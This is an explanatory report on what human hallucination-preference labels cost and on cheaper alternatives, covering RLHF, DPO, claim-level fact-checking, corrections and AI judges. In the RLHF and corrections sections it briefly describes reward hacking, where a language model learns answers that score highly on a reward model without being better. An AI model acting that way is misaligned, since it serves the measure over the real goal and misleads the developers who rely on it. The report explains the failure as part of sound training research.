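# The Cost of Human Preference Labels for Hallucination, and the Alternatives for Scaling Feedback Data

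## Hallucinations, preference labels and how training uses them

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. A vision-language model does the same with an image as part of its input. Both produce fluent text that can be false. Researchers call a statement in a model's output a hallucination when the source does not support it. The source may be an image, a document or the known facts.

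One way to make hallucinations rarer is to train the model on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the one with fewer false statements as better. Checking every claim in a long answer is slow and expensive for people, so human-labelled datasets stay small. Researchers have responded in five ways: they get more out of fewer human labels, use another AI model as the judge, check claims against documents automatically, train a small model to imitate an expensive labeller, or reuse data that people have already labelled. How well any of this works depends on how accurately the labeller spots false statements and on whether cheap labels still help once a model is trained against them, and researchers disagree about both.

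### Contradicting a source and contradicting the facts

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes a photograph of a riderless motorcycle parked at the side of a road. When the researchers asked for the rider's gender, LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with further training answered that the rider was a man. Anyone can mark both answers false by checking them against the photograph, which labellers already have.

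A false statement about the world is harder to catch. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, but a labeller can't tell that from the prompt or the answers and has to look it up. Researchers call errors like the motorcycle one intrinsic and errors like the birthday one extrinsic.

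Checking a claim requires first choosing a source. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) check whether a named knowledge source supports each claim, not whether the claim is true in general. They used English Wikipedia for biographies. Even then, labellers must sometimes judge a claim by what the source leaves out. One model claimed that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. No sentence on Wikipedia denies this, but her page doesn't mention the film, and she isn't mentioned on the film's page either. The checkers reasonably marked the claim as unsupported, but they had to read both pages in full to do so.

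*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a factual error as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the prompt or with the model's own training data. If a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked after the Paris games of 2024 who hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, the answer is wrong but is not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction helps in diagnosing a model, because training it to abstain when unsure does not update its knowledge. It is much less useful to labellers, who have no practical way to search the training data. *HalluLens* itself uses test questions built from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Labellers would therefore check answers against much the same reference works under either definition.

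### Why imitation alone is not enough

Most of a model's training is imitation. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning it does the same on prompts that come with written answers. Both stages push down a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the written answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to that answer. Lowering the loss raises the probability of $y$. Other answers lose some probability because the total must be one, but the loss does not distinguish a false answer from a true one in different words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes pretraining in similar terms, with the model getting only positive examples of fluent language and no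 true or false labels.

This loss can even favour a less accurate model. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. It is nearly always right, but it incurs a very high loss whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, gets a lower loss. Kalai's group proved that even pretraining on error-free text leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

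Fine-tuning a model on human-written answers may also teach it to hallucinate, according to an argument that Goldberg (2023) restates from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. If an answer contains a fact that the model never learned, fine-tuning still trains the model to produce it. Memorising that one answer does little harm, but a model that generalises from it learns to supply specifics it has not learned. The writers cannot prevent this because they do not know which facts the model has learned. The proposed remedy is to have the model write its own answers and someone else judge them, so that invented facts tend to score badly.

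Imitation can still move a model towards better answers, although it cannot single out a false statement and train the model against it. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) attribute hallucination in vision-language models to the lack of positive and negative feedback, but they found that plain fine-tuning on VQAv2, a human-labelled set of short questions about images, significantly lowered the hallucination rate.

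### What a labeller can return

In this invented example, a reliable encyclopedia records that Elna Varga was born in Szeged in 1921, trained as a botanist, moved to Lisbon in 1956 and described two species of moss. A model writes two biographies of her.

- Answer A: "Elna Varga was born in Szeged in 1921. She trained as a chemist, moved to Lisbon in 1950 and described two species of moss."
- Answer B: "Elna Varga was a botanist from Szeged who moved to Lisbon in 1950."

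Answer A contains two false claims, her training and the year of the move. Answer B contains one. The label depends on the request:

| Request to the labeller | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| Choose between A and B | B is better |
| Score A from 1 to 7 | Perhaps 3; a different labeller might give 4 |
| Judge each claim in A | Born in Szeged: supported. Born in 1921: supported. Trained as a chemist: not supported. Moved to Lisbon: supported. Moved in 1950: not supported. Described two species of moss: supported |
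| Correct A | "chemist" becomes "botanist"; "1950" becomes "1956" |

The standard preference label is a choice between answers. Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers, people hired through an online platform, which of two answers had fewer hallucinations when checked against the image, and asked which was more helpful only if the two tied. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The same labellers also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether it contained a hallucination.

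An annotator's choice gives little information about where the errors are. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. Here, answer B wins but repeats the wrong year. Because both answers contain that error, the label provides no evidence against it.

Verdicts on individual claims show where the errors are. Min and colleagues split each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, because they found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checkers then marked every claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. An answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported, which is four out of six for A and three out of four for B. The score treats all claims as equally important and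 measures only precision, so a model can raise it by saying less. This is partly why B scores higher than A.

A correction also supplies what the model should have written. Yu and colleagues had people rewrite only the hallucinated segments of image descriptions and answers. The corrected texts averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Each corrected text and its original form a preference pair that differs only where the model was wrong.

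Scores and verdicts are just as easy to turn into preference pairs. Tian and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt, score each one for truthfulness, and prefer the higher-scoring answer in every pairing, leaving out ties. Ten answers to one prompt give up to 45 pairs.

### From pairs to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two stages. The developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, a score for the whole answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

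$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $x$ is the prompt (with its image, if there is one), $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, $\sigma$ of the gap between two scores is the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2 points.

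Only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt matters. Adding ten points to all of them changes nothing, so a score is not a count of false claims. It reflects whatever separated preferred from rejected answers in the data, which may include superficial features such as favoured wording.

In the second stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

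$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_p,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The average now runs over prompts $x$ from a set $\mathcal{D}_p$ and over answers $y$ that the model itself produces. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from that copy, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. If the model in training makes an answer ten times as likely as the frozen copy does, the answer's reward drops by about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

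The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. The language model may learn to produce less similar answers that score highly without being any better, a failure known as reward hacking.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best model, $\pi^*$, takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ for a reward function $r$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

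$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is hopelessly expensive to compute, since it sums over all possible answers, but it depends only on the prompt. The reward-model loss uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the part of the reward that remains is a score that the language model itself gives to an answer:

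$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The score is positive if the answer has become likelier than it was under the starting model, and negative if it has become less likely. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this score in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

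Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Imitation does not lower the probability of rejected answers. DPO does, but it applies this to the whole answer because the loss has no term for which words were wrong. With B preferred over A, it lowers the probability of the correct birth year and the two species of moss in A as well as the false "chemist". Lambert notes that DPO and its relatives use the same data as RLHF, so the question of who should write the labels applies to both.

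### On-policy data

It also matters where the answers came from. Labelled answers are on-policy if they come from the model in training or a recent version of it ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model). Ouyang and colleagues drew their comparisons from their own models to keep them on-policy, mostly from the fine-tuned starting model and some from later versions. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain why DPO can fail on off-policy answers. If the starting model would almost never write the preferred answer, a single update can multiply that answer's tiny probability many times over. The DPO loss on that pair and its updates then shrink towards zero, although the model is still very unlikely to write the answer. They conclude that strictly off-policy answers can never be learned, which is true only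 in the limit as the starting probability approaches zero, since a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Their experiments still suggest that unlikely answers are hard to learn with DPO, because fine-tuning on the corrected answers first, to make them more likely, improved DPO's results on the same 4,800 examples.

The difficulty affects each common way of building hallucination pairs. Planting errors in a correct answer produces mistakes the model would not have made. Having an expert correct the model's answer can produce text the model would not have written. Sampling both answers from the model avoids these mismatches, but both may then contain the same false claim, as with Varga's move to Lisbon. Lambert cautions that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, though early reports on Claude and Llama 2 describe several rounds of RLHF, which is consistent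 with such a need. If the need is real, old pairs resemble the model's current answers less as training changes the model, and someone has to label new ones.

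## What human hallucination labels cost and why the cost grows

Human checks for hallucination have cost from less than a cent to several dollars per answer. Differences in wages explain part of that range, but differences in the time a labeller needs for each answer explain more.

### A 30-cent comparison and a $4 fact-check

Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or $0.30 each. They set aside 10,000 conversations about images, had their fine-tuned model write new versions of the last answer, and asked crowd workers which of two answers contained less hallucination. The instructions defined a hallucination as an inaccuracy that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports, but the question on the form asked only about the image. Workers therefore had nothing to look up and did not have to list the errors they found.

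Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check one biography. They asked three models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into atomic claims, and human workers corrected the list, merging claims in 34% of cases and splitting them in 18%. A separate group then checked the claims against English Wikipedia. This group consisted of freelancers who advertised fact-checking as a skill, had passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. Each job covered all three models' biographies of the same person, which saved time. The biographies averaged 26 claims from InstructGPT, 35 from ChatGPT and 41 from PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. For a tenth of the biographies, two people checked the claims, and they agreed 96% of the time for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

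A model's FActScore is the share of claims in each answer that the source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers, so refusals do not lower the score. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions closely enough that using one checker per claim is defensible. On subjects where experts disagree, a buyer would need several checkers per claim.

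At $15 to $25 an hour, the $4 cost of fact-checking a biography pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work. Tian and colleagues estimate about 9 minutes per biography, and about $2,000 for all 505. With an average of about 34 claims per biography, these times work out to 16 to 28 seconds per claim. At the same wages, the 30 cents paid for a comparison covers 43 to 72 seconds, in which a crowd worker looks at an image and reads two answers. Checking two biographies costs $8, about 27 times as much as one comparison, mainly because the checkers had to find the evidence themselves and give about 68 verdicts instead of one choice. Each verdict costs about 12 cents, less than the 30 cents for a comparison.

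### The price of 10,000 pairs

The cost of a preference set built from claim checks is roughly

$$C=\frac{N}{1-t}\times a\times k\times\frac{m}{60}\times w\times \ell$$

Here $N$ is the number of usable pairs, $t$ is the share of pairs that end in a tie, $a$ is the number of answers someone has to check per pair, $k$ is the number of claims per answer, $m$ is the minutes per claim, $w$ is the hourly wage and $\ell$ is the number of labellers who check each claim.

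If an answer contains 34 claims, each claim takes 21 seconds to label, and labellers earn $20 an hour, then one answer takes about 12 minutes and costs about $4. Labelling 10,000 pairs of answers, with one labeller per claim and no ties, takes 4,000 hours and costs $80,000. A second labeller for every claim raises the cost to $160,000, while double-checking only a tenth of the answers, as Min and colleagues did, raises it to $88,000.

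Ties waste money because a pair with equal scores gives no label. If a fifth of pairs tie, the buyer pays for 12,500 pairs to keep 10,000, and the cost rises from $80,000 to $100,000. Ties should be fairly rare between long answers with dozens of claims, but they are common between short ones and get more common as the model improves. Suppose each answer makes a single claim and errors in the two answers are independent. A model that is wrong half the time gives one right and one wrong answer in half of its pairs, but a model that is wrong 5% of the time does so in only 9.5%, so labellers have to check more than ten pairs on average to find a usable one. Sun and colleagues avoided this loss by asking about helpfulness when the answers tied, but those labels contain no information about hallucination.

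A buyer can save most by reducing the number of answers checked per pair. Checking ten answers to one prompt costs $40 and gives up to 45 pairs, which lowers $a$ from 2 to 0.22 and the price of a pair from $8 to $0.89. Ten thousand pairs then cost about $8,900, but they cover only about 220 prompts instead of 10,000 and repeat the same few answers. Tian and colleagues used this design for their biographies, with ten answers for each of 296 people in the training set. They scored the answers automatically, but human checks at $4 each would have cost about $11,800.

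### Longer answers and rarer topics

Cost rises in proportion to the number of claims, and models differ a lot in how much they write. Given the same kind of prompt, GPT-4 averaged 61 claims per biography, ChatGPT 37, and Alpaca, a small open model, about 17. At 61 claims per biography, the $80,000 set would cost about $144,000. Min and colleagues estimated that human checks of 6,500 biographies would have cost $26,000, or $4 each. That price is fair on average, because the mean across those biographies is again about 34 claims, but it is far too low for GPT-4's biographies. Checkers also can't cut costs by reading only the opening, because claims became less accurate towards the end of the text in all three models that people checked.

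Claims about rare topics take longer to check. As the people in the prompts became more obscure, the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16%. A checker can stop after finding a supporting sentence, but without one may have to read whole pages, as in the Julia Faye example. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI. Ten each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence on a word, name or date, which is quick to spot. Seven could be identified only by reading an entire page.

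Wikipedia also covers obscure people less thoroughly. When the researchers searched the whole web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about rare subjects, they found support for three. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that appears in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. Three in 30 is a small error, and the sample is tiny, but to avoid it a labeller would have to run a web search for every claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention. Developers can't solve the problem by labelling only claims about famous people, because the errors are concentrated among less famous ones.

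### What labellers charge in 2026

The prices from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, and simple image checks can cost far less. In *DreamRealm* (2026), 12 annotators from professional labelling companies judged whether an edited image supported a proposed answer. They checked 500 samples an hour, or about seven seconds each, at CNY 0.0568 per sample, less than one US cent. The project discarded samples the annotators were unsure about and checked a tenth of the rest. If an annotator failed that check, someone else redid the work. The hourly charge was about CNY 28, or roughly $4, so low pay and very short tasks both contribute to the low price.

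Expert labour, by contrast, has become more expensive. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, reports in *AI Trainer Salary* that pay for AI trainers of all kinds averaged $31 an hour in early 2026, with a range from $12 to more than $200. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's own contractors averaged $86 an hour in January. The Swedish business site Dagens PS later reported $111 in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, with advertised rates of $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said that AI developers wanted three to four times as many experts as the company could supply. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour by October.

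Such headline rates are not typical. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks job advertisements across platforms, and on 4 December 2026 the median for law ranged from $20 at one platform to $141 at another. For medicine and nursing, the range was $37 to $180. The median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90. Workers may also receive much less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that offered €26 an hour or more for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. The developer also pays whatever the recruiter charges on top of wages.

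The next table applies some of these wages to the worked example, with 12 minutes per answer, one labeller and no ties.

| Labeller | Hourly rate | One answer | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance fact-checker, 2023 | $20 | $4.00 | $80,000 |
| Average AI trainer, early 2026 | $31 | $6.20 | $124,000 |
| Mathematics or science specialist, December 2026 | $90 | $18.00 | $360,000 |
| Average Mercor contractor, 2026 | $111 | $22.20 | $444,000 |
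| Attorney at the top advertised rate, October 2026 | $400 | $80.00 | $1,600,000 |

Specialists may need more than twelve minutes, because checking a claim about drug interactions in the medical literature takes more reading than one Wikipedia page. These wages are also for AI training work in general, including writing difficult problems, and nobody has published comparable rates for hallucination checks alone.

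### Discarded and stale labels

A buyer also pays for labels that never reach training. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid people to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples once the researchers had thrown out unreliable workers' labels. Local students, recruited more carefully, were cheaper at $68.75. Crowd workers still cost less per correct label, at $59.82 per 100 against $85.13 for the students, but a buyer who doesn't know the right answers can't pick out the correct labels. The task has nothing to do with hallucination, but the same problem arises wherever a buyer has to pay workers before finding out which of them are reliable.

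Good labels can also grow less useful as the model's answers become less like the ones people labelled. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call a reward model trained on such labels "stale". One remedy is to periodically train a new reward model on freshly labelled answers from the latest model, but this takes time. Sun and colleagues decided against collecting labels repeatedly for their vision-language model, partly because of the cost. They also doubted that more preference data would make their reward model much better at detecting hallucinations.

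Each round costs another $C$. Lambert mentions that Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. Fourteen rounds of 10,000 claim-checked pairs would cost $1.12 million at $8 a pair. A developer could spend less by making each round smaller or asking for quick comparisons instead of claim checks, but would then get less information from each round. AI labels go stale in the same way but cost much less to replace.

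Lambert's account of how developers buy preference data suggests that waste is routine. He treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. That would pay for about 1.7 million comparisons at $0.30 each, or 62,500 claim-checked pairs at $8 each. The vendor might deliver the data in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer uses the early batches to refine the instructions and expects to discard a larger share of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the team may have to keep collecting labels for answers from a model it has little confidence in.

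Postponing delivery is hard because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, particularly in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding. If the training code isn't ready when the data arrives, the labels may go stale before anyone uses them. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of these labels probably never contribute to a final model. New customers can also have trouble because vendors favour large or famous buyers, and some vendors have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

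His description covers preference data in general. Delays are probably worse for hallucination labels that require checking claims, because each label takes longer to replace. He also notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the collection methods. This helps explain why some of the best-documented prices still come from 2023 academic projects.

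### Price comparisons with AI labels

Researchers who compare human and AI labels nearly always find the AI labels much cheaper, but their estimates leave out different costs. Lee and colleagues estimated that it costs $0.67 to have a person choose between two summaries of a Reddit post and $0.06 to have a model do it. For the human price, they applied Google Cloud's list price for classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, to an average of 304 words for the post and its summaries. For the AI price, they counted 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens at GPT-4's rates at the time, then doubled the result because they ask the model twice, swapping the order of the summaries the second time.

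They acknowledge leaving out the cost of training annotators, the difference in cost between experts and crowd workers, and the work of setting up the AI labeller. Neither figure is the actual cost of their own labels, because they used Google's PaLM 2 as the AI labeller and took the human labels from existing datasets. The task was also to choose the better summary overall, with the original post provided, so labellers did not have to search for evidence.

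Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, report a far wider gap. They had GPT-3.5 compare nine answers to each prompt, which cost ¥0.32 per prompt, or ¥0.35 with extra steps to check whether answers were correct. They put the human price at about ¥150 per prompt, which is lower than their per-pair price implies. Three annotators cost ¥6.3 per pair, so the 36 pairs among nine answers would cost ¥227. Each annotator's share is ¥2.1 per pair, or about $0.30, the same as Sun and colleagues paid.

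The larger omission is label quality. People reviewed samples of the AI labels and found that 59% of the basic ones and 68% of the improved ones were right, compared with about 50% for guessing. The extra steps also need a standard answer to each question. If the dataset lacks those answers, someone has to write them, and the ¥0.35 does not cover that work.

For image data, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the cost of labelling 16,000 preference pairs in three ways. Human labelling would cost $4,800, GPT-4V $1,600, and a pipeline built around the paper's own trained hallucination detector $600. The human price is again $0.30 a pair, but the paper gives the human time as 20 seconds or more per sample. At exactly 20 seconds, $0.30 amounts to $54 an hour, so the price and the time probably come from different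 sources. The paper does not break down the totals, so the $600 may or may not include the GPT-4 and GPT-4V labels used to train the detector. It also lists the 5.7 hours of training separately from the labelling time, and including them cuts the time saved relative to GPT-4V from three-eighths to about a fifth.

More recent AI labels cost very little. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) estimates that it cost $535 to have GPT-4o mark the false words in about 70,000 answers. For comparison, it estimates that human labels for the 5,934 question-answering answers in the RAGTruth dataset cost roughly $3,000. Two annotators, paid $25 an hour, marked each of those answers against reference documents. At $3,000, each annotator would have had about 36 seconds to read an answer with its documents and mark the errors, which seems short, so the real cost may well have been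 higher. The $535 covers only labelling, not the earlier step in which GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o also had those references when it labelled.

*MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, used two GPT models to judge individual claims and spent about $50 on 13,000 requests. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives an idea of prices with a newer model. It compared GPT-5.2 with crowd workers paid £9 an hour on hate speech in TikTok comments, a task with short texts and no sources to check.

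| Comparison | One label covers | Human price | AI price | Human price divided by AI price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A choice between two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Li and colleagues | Nine answers to one prompt | ¥150 | ¥0.32–0.35 | 430–470 |
| Xiao and colleagues | A preference pair about an image | $0.30 | $0.10 (GPT-4V), $0.04 (own pipeline) | 3 and 8 |
| Rykov and colleagues | The false words in one answer | $0.51 | $0.008 | About 65 |
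| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | A verdict on one comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | About 75 |

The ratios vary so much because they depend on the human task, the AI model and the number of people who label each item, so AI's advantage over people is not fixed. The annotators in *DreamRealm* charged about 0.8 cents to check an answer against an image, almost exactly what GPT-4o cost per answer for Rykov and colleagues. The tasks differ, since GPT-4o had to mark individual words, but for a quick yes-or-no check against an image, human labels can be as cheap as AI labels were in 2025. But if people have to look up dozens of claims in a long answer, labeling it costs several dollars at current wages, and it can cost $20 or more for specialist subjects.

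## The case for fewer and better human labels

The $80,000 price of 10,000 claim-checked pairs assumes that people check every claim in both answers and that every pair needs a person. Researchers who want to keep people as the standard have tried to drop one assumption or the other. Their case is strong because developers test a cheaper labeller by comparing it with people, so they need good human labels whatever else they use. On this view, human labels are worth their price, but developers waste them by asking people to choose between two long answers, which reveals little about where the errors are, and by paying for labels on pairs that an AI model would have labelled correctly.

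### Corrections instead of rankings

Yu and colleagues changed the labeling task by asking people to correct the false segments in a model's responses. The responses came from Muffin, an open vision-language model, which they gave 1,400 prompts about images. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

They asked for corrections because two answers usually differ in more than accuracy. They write the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as

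$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the real preference, such as being true to the image. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, features that happen to accompany preferred answers but that no labeller cares about, such as favourite words. $Y_n$ is noise, the many ways of wording the same content. In the invented biographies of Elna Varga, answer B won because it contained one false claim fewer, but it was also shorter and put everything in one sentence. A model trained on that pair has no way to separate the difference that earned the label from the others. Averaging out the noise takes more pairs, which the developer has to buy. Shallow bias remains however many pairs there are, and a model that learns it is on the way to reward hacking. If the labeller instead changes only "chemist" to "botanist" in answer A, the two versions differ almost only in $Y_p$.

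Yu and colleagues also changed the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a corrected word counts no more than any other. They replaced that sum with a weighted average:

$$L_\pi(x,y)=\frac{1}{|U|+\gamma|C|}\left[\sum_{i\in U}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\in C}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is a token and $y_{<i}$ is the text before it. $U$ is the set of tokens the labeller did not change, $C$ is the set of tokens in the changed segments, and $|U|$ and $|C|$ are their sizes. The weight $\gamma$ is set to 5, so each changed token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. Dividing by the total weight keeps longer answers from scoring higher. An answer's DPO score becomes $\beta\big[L_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)-L_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x,y)\big]$, and the rest of the loss stays the same.

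Suppose a photograph shows three bicycles, the model writes "A brown dog sits beside two bicycles", and the labeller changes "two" to "three". If each word is one token, the changed word carries 5/11 (45%) of the weight instead of 1/7 (14%).

To test the result, people marked the false segments in each model's answers to 146 prompts. Fifty of the prompts asked for detailed image descriptions, and the rest were mostly short questions.

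| Model | Answers with a false object | Answers with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| Muffin after fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| The same, plus corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| The same, plus corrections with the weighted loss (RLHF-V) | 21.9% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 37.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4V | 22.6% | 45.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% fall in hallucination, is the relative fall in answers with a false object, from 33.6% to 21.9%. Hallucinations of every kind fell by 26%, and half of that drop came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, an older set of short questions about images, before the model was trained on any corrections. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone did not reduce false objects, however, so that improvement came from the corrections.

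The weighted loss contributed much less than the corrections. It beat ordinary DPO by two percentage points, or three answers out of 146, and the two tied on objects. In the dog example, both versions of the sentence begin with the same five words, which add the same amount to both scores and cancel in the loss. This suggests that ordinary DPO already concentrates on the correction when the two answers are otherwise identical, so the extra weight changes little.

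### Corrections against rankings

LLaVA-RLHF, the model that Sun and colleagues trained with their 10,000 rankings, hallucinated in 72.6% of answers, against 55.5% for RLHF-V, which was trained on 1,400 corrections. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the models differ in other ways. LLaVA-RLHF started from another model and used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. It also tends to add long elaborations to its answers, and each extra sentence can introduce another error. Both models were fine-tuned on VQAv2, LLaVA-RLHF before the rankings were used, which reduces any unfair advantage RLHF-V got from that dataset. Since VQAv2 is also labelled by people, both models relied on far more human labelling than the 1,400 or 10,000 labels suggest.

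Yu and colleagues ran a better test by keeping their own model and replacing their corrections with 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF rankings that concerned hallucination. About 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate as much as the 2,200 rankings. At Sun and colleagues' price of $0.30 each, the rankings cost $660, so 200 corrections would be cheaper if each cost less than $3.30. At that price, a labeller on $20 an hour could spend almost ten minutes on each correction, which should be plenty for one image and about 64 words of text.

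Even this test favours the corrections somewhat, because annotators corrected Muffin's own answers, whereas the rankings compared answers from Sun and colleagues' model. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training on labels for the model's own mistakes. Consistent with this, when Yu and colleagues used their corrections to train LLaVA, the number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% and the share of answers containing one fell by only 5.9%. If corrections work best on the model that made the errors, a developer has to collect new ones for each new model, though a few hundred at a time is affordable.

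Corrections also keep the training text within the model's abilities. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed image descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. This fits the argument Goldberg took from Schulman, that training a model to imitate answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. A labeller who changes "two" to "three" only corrects the count of something the model had already described.

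Training on human corrections may make a model's answers less detailed. On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers against a reference, RLHF-V did better than Muffin in conversation (93.1 against 89.3) but worse in detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7). Deleting a false object is often the easiest way to correct a sentence, and a model could learn from many such deletions to mention less, which is the kind of shallow bias that corrections are supposed to remove. But the evidence is mixed, because RLHF-V's answers scored higher than Muffin's for informativeness on another benchmark.

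### Finding the labels an AI judge got wrong

A developer can also save human work by choosing which items people label. Four recent projects have tried this, all with general preferences, such as which answer is more helpful, rather than hallucination labels.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and then looked for labels that were probably wrong. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, used it to score both answers in each pair, and subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns the reward model learned from the data as a whole, while a label with a gap close to zero or negative fits them badly and is more likely to be wrong.

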